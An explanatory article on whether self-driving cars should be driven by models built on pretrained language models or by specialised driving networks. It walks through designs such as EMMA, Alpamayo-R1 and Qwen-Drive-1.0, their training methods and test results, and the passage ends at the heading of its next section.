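# Language models or specialised driving models for self-driving cars

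## How self-driving software works, and what the dispute is about

A self-driving car has cameras and usually other sensors, and its software turns their readings into steering, acceleration and braking. Many times a second, the software produces a trajectory, the positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds, and simpler code makes the car follow it. Developers disagree about what should choose the trajectory. Some start with a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text that acquires a great deal of general knowledge in the process, and train it to drive. Others use specialised driving models, which are networks trained only on driving. Still others run the two kinds together.

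How much the choice of model matters depends on what the human in the car still has to do. The industry grades automation from 0 to 5, and most of the argument concerns levels 2 and 4. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) works this way. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes it as a system that can drive all the way to a chosen destination while the driver stays ready to take over at any instant. At level 4 the car drives itself within an area and a set of conditions that its operator has fixed, and nobody has to be ready to take over. The robotaxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, operate at this level. If a level 2 car misjudges a cyclist, the driver may brake in time, but a level 4 car has no driver to correct the mistake.

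### One cyclist, three designs

Suppose a car is doing 12 metres a second along a two-way street. A van stands at the kerb 35 metres ahead, and between car and van a cyclist is about to swing out to get round it. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

In a modular stack, the older design, engineers split the job into separately built parts, each of which passes a summary to the next. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual order. Sensors collect camera images, distances from lidar (a laser scanner), speeds from radar, and measurements of the car's own motion. A localisation module matches these to a stored map to work out where on the street the car is. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a stationary van and a cyclist 20 metres ahead moving at 5 metres a second. Prediction forecasts where each object will go, perhaps giving an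 80 per cent chance that the cyclist moves out by a metre and a half. Planning uses these forecasts to pick a trajectory, such as slowing to follow the cyclist past the van. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

After a near miss, an engineer can check such a system's logs to see which part went wrong. For example, the system may have left a cyclist off its object list, or listed her but forecast her movement badly. However, each part works only with what the previous part passes on. If the object list has no entry for where a rider is looking, the planner gets no information about a cyclist glancing over her shoulder before pulling out. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that driving is not a task "where you can just enumerate a set of variables".

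A second weakness is that a module can be optimised for the wrong goal. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a perception module can do well on standard detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. Machine learning doesn't fix this by itself, since the modules in such a stack are often neural networks already, each with its own training target. The number of modules also grows. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an industry that had one model for pedestrians, another for tracking cars and another for traffic lights, and calls the result "modular spaghetti".

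A single end-to-end network takes the same camera images, together with the car's speed and an instruction from the navigation system such as "go straight". Its first layers turn the images into large arrays of numbers, which many designs arrange as a grid seen from above. Later layers combine these arrays across cameras and over time, and a final part called the action head turns them into a trajectory. Engineers don't have to define an entry for the cyclist's glance. If glances helped predict what human drivers did in the training data, the arrays can contain some information about them, though it is hard to find where.

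The earliest networks of this kind produced steering commands directly. Trajectories have since become the usual output because, as Guan and colleagues explain, other software can check a trajectory against the road edge, likely collisions and comfort limits before the car follows it, but can do much less with a steering angle alone. Some cars have a separate system for these checks, called a validation layer, which can reject what the network proposes.

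The third design is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text (Fourati, Jaafar and colleagues, 2026, *Foundation models for autonomous driving*). They then extend it to take images or video as well, making it a vision-language model (VLM). Finally, they train it on driving records until it also produces a trajectory.

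EMMA, a research model from Waymo (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), shows the process most plainly because almost everything apart from the images is text. Its inputs are video from cameras around the car, the route instruction, and the car's recent positions written as numbers. The model can then write a rationale in four steps. For the cyclist, it would roughly describe the scene (clear weather, two-way street, parked van), list the objects that matter with their coordinates ("cyclist at [20.00, 1.10]"), describe what those objects are doing (riding towards the van, likely to move out), and choose one of twelve broad driving decisions, such as slowing down. It then writes the car's future positions, or trajectory, also as text, and ordinary software converts them into acceleration and turning. A rationale written before or alongside the trajectory is called a reasoning trace.

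Underneath, the model is still predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. With *T* for the text input, *V* for the video and *o*₁ … *o*ₙ for the output tokens, the probability of a whole output *O* is

$$P(O \mid T, V) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(o_i \mid o_{<i}, T, V)$$

so each token depends on the inputs and on every token before it. The coordinates of the trajectory come out by the same mechanism as the sentence about the weather. Hwang and colleagues chose plain text for the numbers so that driving could reuse as much as possible of what the model had learned in pretraining, at the cost of more tokens than a purpose-made code would need. Other VLAs do not spell out coordinates. Jiang, Huang and colleagues, in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, list several alternatives, among them special tokens that each stand for an action, and diffusion heads,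 which start from random noise and refine it in steps until it forms a path.

A network can also look ahead without using language. A world model predicts how a scene will develop, often given the car's own action. For example, it can predict how a cyclist will respond if the car brakes or holds its speed. Guan and colleagues distinguish four uses of world models that people tend to conflate: pretraining a network's internal features, generating future scenes, scoring candidate trajectories, and simulating traffic for tests. A world-action model is a driving model that predicts future scenes and chooses its actions without using language.

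### How the networks learn

Developers usually start with imitation learning. They show the network a recorded moment of human driving, compare the trajectory it produces with what the driver did next, and adjust the network to shrink the difference. With enough recordings of people passing cyclists, the network learns to pass cyclists much as people do.

Copying recorded drivers causes two problems. The same view of a junction can call for a left or right turn depending on the destination, so developers add the route instruction as an input. The second problem is harder to solve. Recordings of competent drivers contain few moments in which the car is already too close to a cyclist, so a network that drifts too close has had few examples of how to recover, and its next error may be larger. Guan and colleagues describe how small deviations compound in this way until the car leaves its route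 or hits something. One early remedy, used in a system called ChauffeurNet, was to alter the training examples so that they included recoveries.

Reinforcement learning attacks the problem differently. The model tries things, usually in simulation, and receives a score for the outcome, with points for progress and comfort and heavy penalties for a collision. Training then makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *NoRD*, use a version that is easy to state. For one scene the model proposes a group of *G* trajectories, a simulator gives trajectory *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, and the training signal for it is

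$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training makes a plan more likely the further it scores above the group's average, so the model learns to favour plans that give the cyclist room over those that clip her. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe imitation followed by reinforcement learning as the common two-stage method. They argue that the second stage can go beyond human habits because it rewards safety rather than resemblance to human driving, although it then depends on how well the reward is designed and how realistic the simulator is.

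### What "end-to-end" refers to

According to Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, "end-to-end" refers to a training strategy rather than an architecture, although people often use it as the opposite of "modular". "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," Understanding AI quotes him as saying.

If the planned path passes too close to the cyclist, training calculates how a small change in each of the planner's adjustable numbers would have altered that error, and nudges the numbers accordingly. If perception and prediction feed the planner through learned arrays of numbers, the calculation continues back through prediction, which wrongly had her staying by the kerb, and into perception, which left out the glance that would have shown she was about to move out. One bad path therefore leads to changes in all three parts. In a conventional stack, the correction stops at the boundary between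 modules, and an engineer has to work out which module to retrain.

UniAD, a research system from 2023, works this way. It has recognisable parts for detecting, tracking, mapping, predicting and planning, all trained to support the final plan. *A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls this design "modular end-to-end", where "modular" describes the structure and "end-to-end" describes the training. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) uses "end-to-end" more broadly, for any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, however many stages it was trained in. The stricter sense, which requires the final driving error to adjust every part, is more useful here because an engineer can check whether a system meets it.

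### From hand-built stacks to language models

ALVINN steered from camera images with a single network in the 1980s, before most modular stacks existed. Hand-built systems then took over, and Jiang and colleagues say much of the industry followed the model of the vehicles in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. Learned driving came back in 2016 with NVIDIA's PilotNet, a network that copied human steering on real roads. According to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), the British company Wayve used reinforcement learning in 2019 to teach a car to keep its lane on quiet country roads, and a year later had a network imitating human drivers in city traffic. Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network in version 12 of its software, released in 2024. Language models came into use from 2023 on, at first mostly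 to describe scenes and explain decisions while a conventional controller drove. EMMA followed in 2024, and by 2025 researchers were building many VLAs.

### Two ways to test a driver

An open-loop test compares the model's trajectory with a recording. The model sees the moments before the cyclist pulled out and plans; the test measures how far the plan lies from what the human driver actually did, and the recording plays on regardless. The commonest measure is average displacement error. For a plan with *H* future points, where (x̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ) is the planned position at step *i* and (xᵢ, yᵢ) the recorded one, *PAVE* (2025), a dataset of production cars on real roads, defines it as

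$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sqrt{(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 + (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

Average displacement error is the average distance in metres between the two paths at matching times. Final displacement error is the distance at the last point only, and it tends to be larger because small differences grow over time.

The measure is easy to compute and repeatable, but it can score a dangerous plan better than a safe one. Suppose the recorded driver braked and followed the cyclist, while the model planned to pass her widely on an empty road. If the two paths are 1, 2, 5 and 8 metres apart at four successive points, the average error is 4 metres, even though the plan may have been safe. A plan that copies the recorded driver but runs half a metre nearer to the cyclist throughout has an error of only 0.5 metres, yet it might touch her handlebars.

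A closed-loop test lets the model's actions change what it sees next. If the car edges left, the next images come from further left; if it brakes late, it has to deal with being closer to whatever is ahead. Waymo compares open-loop testing to "stepping into a video replay", in which the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In a good closed-loop simulator, cyclists and oncoming cars do react, but such a simulator is expensive, and its roads and people are only as lifelike as its developers make them. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, compromises by simulating the car along its planned path while all other road users move as they did in the recording. It then scores the car for collisions, progress and comfort.

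Either kind of test can also use the wrong situations. Driving has a long tail of situations that are each rare but so numerous that a fleet keeps meeting them. To study them, Waymo assembled about 12 hours of driving for *WOD-E2E* (2025), all from kinds of situation that occur less than 0.03 per cent of the time. A cyclist passing a burning van might qualify.

### Three questions that people run together

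Arguments about "language models for driving" usually treat three separate choices as one: whether the network starts from language-model weights pretrained on the web, whether it produces words while it drives, and whether one network does the whole job. EMMA adds to the confusion because it starts from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, can write out its reasoning, and needs no other driving network. Other designs have only some of these features.

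A system that uses a single network isn't necessarily a language model. PilotNet, for example, used one network to turn camera images into steering commands, and it involved no language. Whether a system uses pretrained weights can also be unclear, because developers can use distillation, which trains a small, fast model to reproduce the outputs or internal features of a large one. Guan and colleagues cite DiMA, which distils a multimodal language model into a vision-based planner during training, so that the car can drive without the language model. The planner has learned from web-pretrained weights but need not contain them.

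NoRD, the model of Rawal and colleagues, uses pretrained language-model weights but writes no sentences. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL, a small vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on web text and images. NoRD's developers cut recorded driving into half-second pieces of path, grouped them into 2,048 typical shapes and gave each shape its own token. The model drives by choosing a sequence of these tokens, with eight making up a four-second plan. Models can also reason without words. The model in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) alternates between tokens for an action it might take and tokens for what would follow, and none of them are English. EMMA does write text, but the text is optional. Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality when the trajectory came before the rationale, so when a car must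 act quickly, it could take the trajectory and cut the explanation off.

Waymo's cars use a web-pretrained model for only part of the driving system. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a vision-language model, trained using Gemini, that works beside a faster sensor network. Both feed a shared decoder, and all three are trained end to end. The system also has a separate validation layer. It is less clear whether this system produces words on the road. A slide in Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, lists "rationales & text tokens" among the outputs of the full foundation model, but that model is too large to run in the car, and the slide does not specify what text, if any, the distilled version produces.

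Waymo also uses Gemini as an assistant for riders, but how well it does that job is not evidence about whether a language model should drive. According to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026), since August 2026 riders in Waymo's new Ojai vehicle have been able to ask a Gemini assistant to adjust the air conditioning or recommend a coffee shop. The assistant can pass on a request to pull over, but according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), it does not otherwise control the car's movement or route and has no access to real-time driving data.

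The number of networks gets the most publicity of the three choices but may matter least. Wayve and Tesla stress that one large network is simple, while Waymo stresses that several are fast and easy to check. But Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system", and Anguelov says "there is no consensus yet if it should be one component." The deeper disagreement is about the pretrained weights, and whether what a network learns from web text and images helps it handle the cyclist, or more unusual things, enough to justify its size and slowness.

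## The case for building on a general-purpose language model

Developers who start from web-pretrained weights hope to get sensible driving in situations that their recordings hardly contain. Their argument has four premises:

1. Most of the failures left in a good driving system happen in rare situations.
2. No practical amount of recorded driving covers those situations.
3. Pretraining on web text and images gives a model knowledge that applies to many of them.
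4. Fine-tuning on driving data carries that knowledge into the trajectory.

The premise about recordings rests partly on arithmetic, but the others have to be tested. Developers can cite many rare events, and language models that describe them well. They have published far fewer experiments on whether that knowledge affects the car's planned trajectory, and a car that can describe a burning van perfectly might not drive any better as a result.

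### Rare events and recorded driving

In a 2025 conference talk, Vincent Vanhoucke of Waymo listed events that worry developers: a barbecue grill falling off a truck, toddlers loose in the road, falling skateboarders, floods and falling trees. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a VLA of the same name, argues that a network that learns by imitation is least reliable in such events because it gets few examples of them.

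That is a reason to expect failures, but it doesn't show how many occur. To establish the premise, a developer would have to sort a mature fleet's crashes and near misses by how common each situation was, and neither Vanhoucke nor NVIDIA provides such a count. Cars also misjudge ordinary gaps in ordinary traffic, which they encounter all day.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and the Huazhong University of Science and Technology, concludes that no finite set of drives can include everything a car will meet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are a thousand kinds of odd event and a car meets each kind once in a million hours. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities. A collection of that size would hold about 80 odd events, and no example of most of the thousand kinds. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would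 meet about ten odd events every day.

But a driver doesn't need to have seen everything, and a network with no grills in its training data may still brake for a large object in its lane. It therefore matters how much driving data a network can use before it stops improving, and the published results differ. Hwang and colleagues trained EMMA on between 3 and 100 per cent of Waymo's 24 million internal driving scenarios, and it was still improving at the full amount. NVIDIA trained a small version of its model on 100,000 to 2 million video clips. The model proposed six trajectories, and NVIDIA measured the average distance over six seconds between the recorded drive and the closest of the six. This error fell from 1.016 metres with 100,000 clips to 0.880 with 500,000, but only to 0.874 with 2 million. That is weaker evidence of a limit than it appears, because the test consisted mostly of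 ordinary driving and NVIDIA held the number of training steps fixed, so the model saw each clip less often as the collection grew.

### What web pretraining supplies

Vanhoucke's slides include a vision-language model's response to a picture of an overturned car across streetcar tracks. The response mentioned the emergency responders and recommended slowing down a lot, preparing to stop, and taking another route if possible. The model also answered that the car could stay for an hour when it was shown a parking sign and told that it was 4pm on a Wednesday. The driving model in *DriveVLM* (2024) recognised a traffic officer's gesture as permission to proceed and allowed for a tricycle rider on the right. A specialised driving model could also learn to respond to such a gesture, but only from drives that included it.

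Developers chose these examples to make their case. The Qwen team ran a broader test, asking a range of models questions about road scenes. Qwen3.5-4B, a general VLM with four billion parameters, averaged 63.5 across six measures before any adaptation to driving. The highest-scoring model that other developers had adapted to driving or robotics averaged 60.3. A model evidently learns a good deal about roads from web pretraining.

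The same model did very badly on a different task, in which it had to pick out the objects that should determine the car's next move and also name the right move. It got both right 2.6 per cent of the time, rising to 41.3 per cent after training on driving data that included explanations of the same type. Answer format may explain part of the gap. The Qwen team give it as a possible reason why one of NVIDIA's own driving models scored only 3.4 per cent, and it may have affected the general models too. Still, the web seems to teach models to describe a street much better than it teaches them to recognise which objects in view should make the car brake.

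*OpenDriveVLA* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) supports the use of VLMs for driving but also notes that they judge three-dimensional scenes poorly because they learn mainly from flat, static images. They also sometimes confidently describe things that aren't there. Developers who use VLMs for driving accept that the models need further training but disagree about how much and what kind.

### EMMA and the attempt to transfer the knowledge

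With EMMA, its 2024 driving model, Waymo tried to carry a language model's knowledge over to driving by changing the language model as little as possible. Waymo built EMMA on Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small Gemini model, and EMMA writes its trajectory as text. One of its answers begins "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01", which places the car 0.83 metres ahead after 0.2 seconds and 1.72 metres ahead after 0.4 seconds.

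A result from a related task suggests that writing the output as text helps. When EMMA described the lanes ahead as lists of points, adding brackets, semicolons and the word "and" improved its accuracy by up to 10 per cent, although these additions gave no information about the road. Hwang and colleagues attribute the improvement to Gemini's pretraining on language.

Waymo produced the training examples for EMMA's four-part rationale without human writers. Existing perception and prediction models picked out the important road users, Gemini described them, and a simple rule derived the driving decision from the recorded speeds (for instance, "Brake, then keep low speed"). On Waymo's internal data, the rationale improved planning by 6.7 per cent. Naming the decision by itself improved it by 3.0 per cent, and naming the critical objects improved it by 1.5 per cent. Describing the weather and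 the road made no difference.

Waymo compared EMMA with improved versions of two of its specialised models, MotionLM and Wayformer. EMMA's average error five seconds ahead was 0.681 metres, compared with 0.696 for MotionLM and 0.628 for Wayformer. EMMA did better than Wayformer only after Waymo added more than 200,000 hours of internal driving data, which reduced EMMA's error to 0.610 metres, or 0.543 with the rationale. The final EMMA had the advantage of far more driving data than the specialised models, but the disadvantage of working from camera images and the car's own past motion. MotionLM received a finished map and the positions of other road users, which Waymo had prepared using lidar and human labels.

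Hwang and colleagues trained EMMA twice on nuScenes, a public set of a thousand 20-second driving scenes, starting once from Gemini's weights and once from random weights. The average error over three seconds was 0.32 metres with Gemini's weights and 0.37 metres without them. Everything else was the same, so pretraining reduced the error by about 14 per cent.

The effect is real, but it doesn't establish the fourth premise. nuScenes holds only about six hours of driving, and a network with so little training data should gain most from pretraining. The scenes are also easy, and Hwang and colleagues admit that a program can solve many of them by extending the car's past motion. In the same table, a small network that receives no images scores 0.35. A more useful experiment would train the randomly initialised network on Waymo's 200,000 hours as well, then test both versions on rare events.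 If the two performed equally well, web pretraining would be a substitute for driving data that a large company already has. If the pretrained version still did better on the rare events, the argument for language models would be much stronger.

Hwang and colleagues show individual scenes instead of such a test. EMMA planned a lane change to avoid a ladder on a freeway, and it slowed for a squirrel although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels. It may have slowed because Gemini's knowledge of animals carried over, but a specialised network that had learned to slow for any small moving thing would have done the same.

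Hwang and colleagues acknowledged several limits of EMMA. It processed at most four frames of video, so it had little memory, and it could not use lidar or radar. It needed more computation than conventional driving models, and testing it properly in closed loop required computationally demanding simulation of camera images. Its rationale could differ from its trajectory. The failures they published include one in which EMMA planned to pass too close to a motorbike and another in which it missed a distant oncoming vehicle for one frame while planning to move left.

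### How Alpamayo-R1 works

Alpamayo-R1 separates the two things that EMMA does with text. It writes its reasoning in words, and a different part of the model produces the path. NVIDIA arranges each training example as a sequence,

$$[\,o_{\text{image}},\; o_{\text{egomotion}},\; \text{Reason},\; \tau\,]$$

where the *o* terms are the camera images and the car's recent motion, *Reason* is the reasoning trace, and *τ* is the trajectory. The model produces each part from everything before it, so the trajectory can depend on the words. In NVIDIA's experiments the images came from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. A vision encoder turns each image into tokens, 160 of them for an image of 448 by 280 pixels. Developers can add a route instruction or a user's command as text.

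The images and text go into Cosmos-Reason, a VLM that NVIDIA built for robots and vehicles. Its first version also started from a web-trained model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, according to the Qwen team. NVIDIA trained it further on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world, and then on 100,000 driving examples. This made it better at answering questions about road scenes. Its seven-billion-parameter version scored 66.2 on one public test, compared with 62.2 for the Qwen model of the same size.

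**The Chain of Causation data.** NVIDIA's researchers thought that existing collections of driving explanations taught models bad habits. Some explanations were vague ("be cautious"), and others cited irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather. Labellers also often watched the whole video before writing, so they explained a manoeuvre by something that happened only after the driver began it. Training a model on such explanations encourages it to make up causes, because it can't see future events when it chooses a manoeuvre.

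The labelling procedure is designed to prevent all this. Software first finds clips in which the driver clearly responds to something, and marks a moment about half a second before the response begins. A labeller watches only the two seconds before that moment and lists what might matter, such as a parked van and the cyclist swinging out to pass it. The labeller then watches the next six seconds and chooses at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list of fifteen, which includes yielding, following a lead vehicle and nudging within the lane. Finally, the labeller writes a short explanation that links the decision to causes listed earlier, for example "Slow to follow the cyclist, who is moving out around the parked van."

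People do this for roughly a tenth of the data, and a second person checks each of their labels. Large general models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest by a similar procedure, and the result is 700,000 labelled video segments. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade the explanations by answering true-or-false questions about them, and its verdicts agreed with human ones 92 per cent of the time. On this measure, the structured explanations scored 133 per cent higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. A grader from outside the family of models that wrote the labels would be preferable, though the agreement with people is reassuring.

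**The action head.** Alpamayo-R1 doesn't predict positions directly, because errors in the recorded positions made training unstable. It predicts 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second: an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ*, which measures how tightly the path bends. Simple equations then give the speed *v* and heading *θ* at each step:

$$v_{i+1} = v_i + a_i\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \kappa_i v_i\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa_i a_i\,\Delta t^2$$

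If a car travelling at 12 metres per second brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 1.19 metres in the next tenth of a second and slows to 11.8 metres per second. Adding up these steps gives a path that a car can physically follow.

The head finds these numbers by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method. Let *c* be the full list of accelerations and curvatures from a recorded drive, and *ε* a list of random numbers of the same length. During training, NVIDIA mixes the two in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1,

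$$c_t = t\,c + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

and trains the head to predict *c* − *ε*, the direction that leads from the noise to the real plan. On the road, the head starts with pure noise and takes a few small steps, usually five or ten, each in the direction that it predicts:

$$c_{t+\delta} = c_t + \delta\; v_\Theta(c_t,\, o,\, \text{Reason})$$

Here *v*<sub>Θ</sub> is the head's prediction. It depends on the language model's stored internal state after the model has processed the images and generated its reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the path. Different starting noise can give different plans, such as passing the cyclist or waiting behind her.

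NVIDIA compared this flow-matching head with a version that wrote the trajectory token by token. Flow matching gave slightly more accurate plans (an error of 0.644 metres against 0.681) and much smoother ones. About 97 per cent of its trajectories kept acceleration within a comfortable range, compared with 44 per cent for the other version. Flow matching is also faster, and the whole model responds in 99 milliseconds on a workstation-class processor.

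NVIDIA first teaches the VLM to drive by having it predict recorded accelerations and curvatures as special tokens, and trains the flow-matching head alongside it. Errors in the head don't alter the language model, which protects what it has already learned. In the next stage, the model learns to write Chain of Causation explanations together with trajectories. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which compares each attempt with its group's average, as in NoRD.

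The score in that last stage has three parts. A large reasoning model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against the labelled one. A set of rules checks whether the trajectory matches the explanation. The third part rewards closeness to the human trajectory and penalises collisions and jerky motion. NVIDIA found that it needed the combination. Rewarding the explanation alone raised its grade from 3.1 to 4.5, but the share of trajectories that matched their explanations dropped from 62 to 53 per cent. With all the rewards, that share rose to 83 per cent, and close encounters with other road users fell from 6.9 to 3.7 per cent. A match between explanation and trajectory doesn't prove that the explanation caused the trajectory.

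### What the comparison with a trajectory-only model tests

NVIDIA reports that reasoning improved planning by up to 12 per cent on difficult scenes in a model with half a billion parameters. The comparison included an intermediate version that output only brief action labels, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", before its trajectory. The table gives the error of the best of six trajectories, in metres over six seconds.

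| Model size and test | Trajectory only | Action labels, then trajectory | Chain of Causation, then trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, difficult scenes, with route | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |
| 0.5 billion, ordinary scenes, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 billion, ordinary scenes, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| 3 billion, ordinary scenes, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |

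The full explanations did best in every row. But on the difficult scenes, the model achieved about half of the gain when it only labelled its own actions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a manoeuvre before drawing the path, rather than from explaining causes.

The 12 per cent is the gain from adding text to a model that already has web pretraining, not the advantage of a language model over a specialised driving model. Every model in the table is built on a pretrained language model. The trajectory-only version starts from the same pretrained network, has had the same general driving training, and learns from the same 700,000 segments, but without the text. Testing what the pretraining itself adds would need a third model with the same driving data and no language model underneath.

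General models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations, and NVIDIA describes this as a way of distilling their world knowledge into the data. The model trained on the explanations therefore receives outside knowledge that the trajectory-only model does not. The gain could come from reasoning in words while driving, from better training data, or from both. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a model on the explanations and then having it drive without writing any.

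NVIDIA also tested the models in closed loop, using 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in its AlpaSim simulator. Other road users repeated their recorded movements. The share of scenarios in which the car left the drivable area fell from 17 to 11 per cent, a reduction of 35 per cent. The fall in close encounters, from 4 per cent (±3 percentage points) to 3 per cent (±2), is less convincing. NVIDIA describes it as a 25 per cent reduction, but in 75 scenarios it means about two encounters instead of three. The average distance between incidents that were the car's fault hardly changed (0.86 and 0.87 kilometres).

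The Qwen team later ran the ten-billion-parameter release of Alpamayo-R1 through 916 AlpaSim scenarios. It left the road in 17 per cent of them and had a close encounter in 19 per cent, though it was at fault in only 6 per cent. The scenarios differ from NVIDIA's 75, so these figures don't contradict the earlier ones, but they give a better idea of how often the model has such incidents. NVIDIA has also driven a test car with Alpamayo-R1 through city streets without human intervention. The company gives no distance or failure rate, so the drive shows that the system runs in a real car but is little evidence of how safe it is.

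If general knowledge helps with driving, larger models should plan better because they hold more of it. NVIDIA found an 11 per cent lower error with a seven-billion-parameter model than with a half-billion-parameter one, but the smallest model also had a different vision encoder, so size may not account for all of the difference. Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference between sizes when they tested OpenDriveVLA on nuScenes. Models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters had average errors of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.33 metres. Perhaps nuScenes is too easy for a larger model to show an advantage.

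In NVIDIA's table, with no route given, increasing model size from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters left the trajectory-only model's error almost unchanged (0.971 and 0.976 metres), but cut the error of the model that wrote explanations by 5 per cent. A larger model's extra knowledge may help mainly when the model can express it before choosing a path. Two model sizes on one test set are weak evidence for this, but the idea deserves a proper experiment.

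### Qwen-Drive-1.0 and how much to change the language model

A language model fine-tuned on driving for long enough may also lose its general abilities, and with them the knowledge about overturned cars and traffic officers that fine-tuning was supposed to transfer. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. Qwen-Drive-1.0, released in 2026, is an attempt to avoid it.

The design leaves the architecture of Qwen3.5-4B unchanged and attaches two separate modules. One uses the model's internal features to build a top-down view of objects, occupied space and road markings. Engineers can inspect this view, and producing it forces the features to contain three-dimensional information. The other module, the Planning Expert, has about 1.1 billion parameters and does the same job as Alpamayo-R1's action head. It reads the model's stored internal state and uses flow matching to produce 50 positions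 covering the next five seconds.

Training changes the VLM's weights but not its architecture, and it has four stages. In the first, the VLM's weights stay fixed while the perception module learns to use them. In the second, the two train together on driving questions, three-dimensional scenes and general material, which makes up about a quarter of the examples and is included to prevent forgetting. In the last two stages, the VLM is fixed again while the Planning Expert learns, first from recorded drives and then by reinforcement learning.

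This works as a defence against forgetting. The model's average on ten tests of general knowledge and recognition fell only from 67.4 to 66.4. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, averaged 14.7 on the same tests, though much of the shortfall may be due to answers in the wrong format.

It is less clear whether the preserved knowledge improves driving. The Qwen team trained a Planning Expert on three versions of the VLM and tested the plans on Waymo's collection of rare situations, where human raters had scored several possible trajectories for each scene. The planner scored 7.88 with the VLM's original weights. Training the VLM on driving questions raised this to 7.91, and adding three-dimensional perception raised it to 7.96. The human drivers scored 8.13.

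With a general-purpose VLM that had no training on driving, the planner scored 7.88. Training the VLM on driving raised the share of scenes in which it identified both the causes and the right decision from about 3 per cent to 41 per cent, but the planning score rose by only 0.03. The general model may already have given the planner nearly everything it could use, which would support building on language models. Alternatively, the planner may rely largely on its other inputs, which are the car's speed, past path and route instruction, plus some basic visual features. A run with a vision encoder that had never seen web data would help to decide between these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

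Written reasoning made little difference here too. It raised the score on Waymo's separate test scenes from 7.76 to 7.78, a much smaller gain than NVIDIA's 12 per cent, although the two teams measured different things.

In simulation, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 drove better than Qwen-Drive-1.0, the model that had kept its general abilities. The Qwen team measured the distance driven per incident that was the car's fault, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.45 against 0.37 for Qwen-Drive-1.0. NVIDIA had far more driving data, which may fully explain the difference. If so, driving data helped more than general knowledge in these scenarios.

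### Instructions, explanations and shared work

Supporters claim some benefits that don't depend on rare events. A passenger could tell the car to pull up after the bus stop, and a language model can take such a request as input without engineers having to anticipate it. OpenDriveVLA and Alpamayo-R1 both accept text commands, and software can transcribe speech. The evidence so far is modest. Zhou and colleagues show selected cases of their model following high-level driving commands, which doesn't establish that it can handle whatever a passenger might say. A developer could also use a separate language model to translate requests into route instructions for a specialised driving model.

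NVIDIA emphasises explanations more than any other benefit. A reasoning trace lets an engineer see, for example, what the model wrote about a cyclist before the car pulled out, and another program could check the trace for errors while the car is moving. Reinforcement learning can also grade the trace as well as the path. The trace is much less useful for all of these purposes if it sounds plausible but had no part in the decision.

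Another advantage is that one model can do several jobs. Hwang and colleagues trained EMMA to plan, detect objects and map lanes at the same time. Detection improved by 5.5 per cent compared with a model trained for that alone, and lane mapping by 2.4 per cent. Planning improved by 1.4 per cent with a margin of error of 2.8, so there is no good evidence that the extra tasks made EMMA a better driver. The Qwen team's reason is more commercial. Carmakers are moving the driving software and the cabin assistant onto one shared computer, and a model that can still hold a conversation after learning to drive could serve both, without the need for a second model.

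A large model can be useful without running in a car. NVIDIA suggests that developers use its open ten-billion-parameter Alpamayo model to find interesting scenes in recorded driving, label them with explanations and possible trajectories, and train smaller models by distillation. Its speed hardly matters for these jobs, and engineers can discard its mistakes before they reach a vehicle.

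## The case for models trained only to drive

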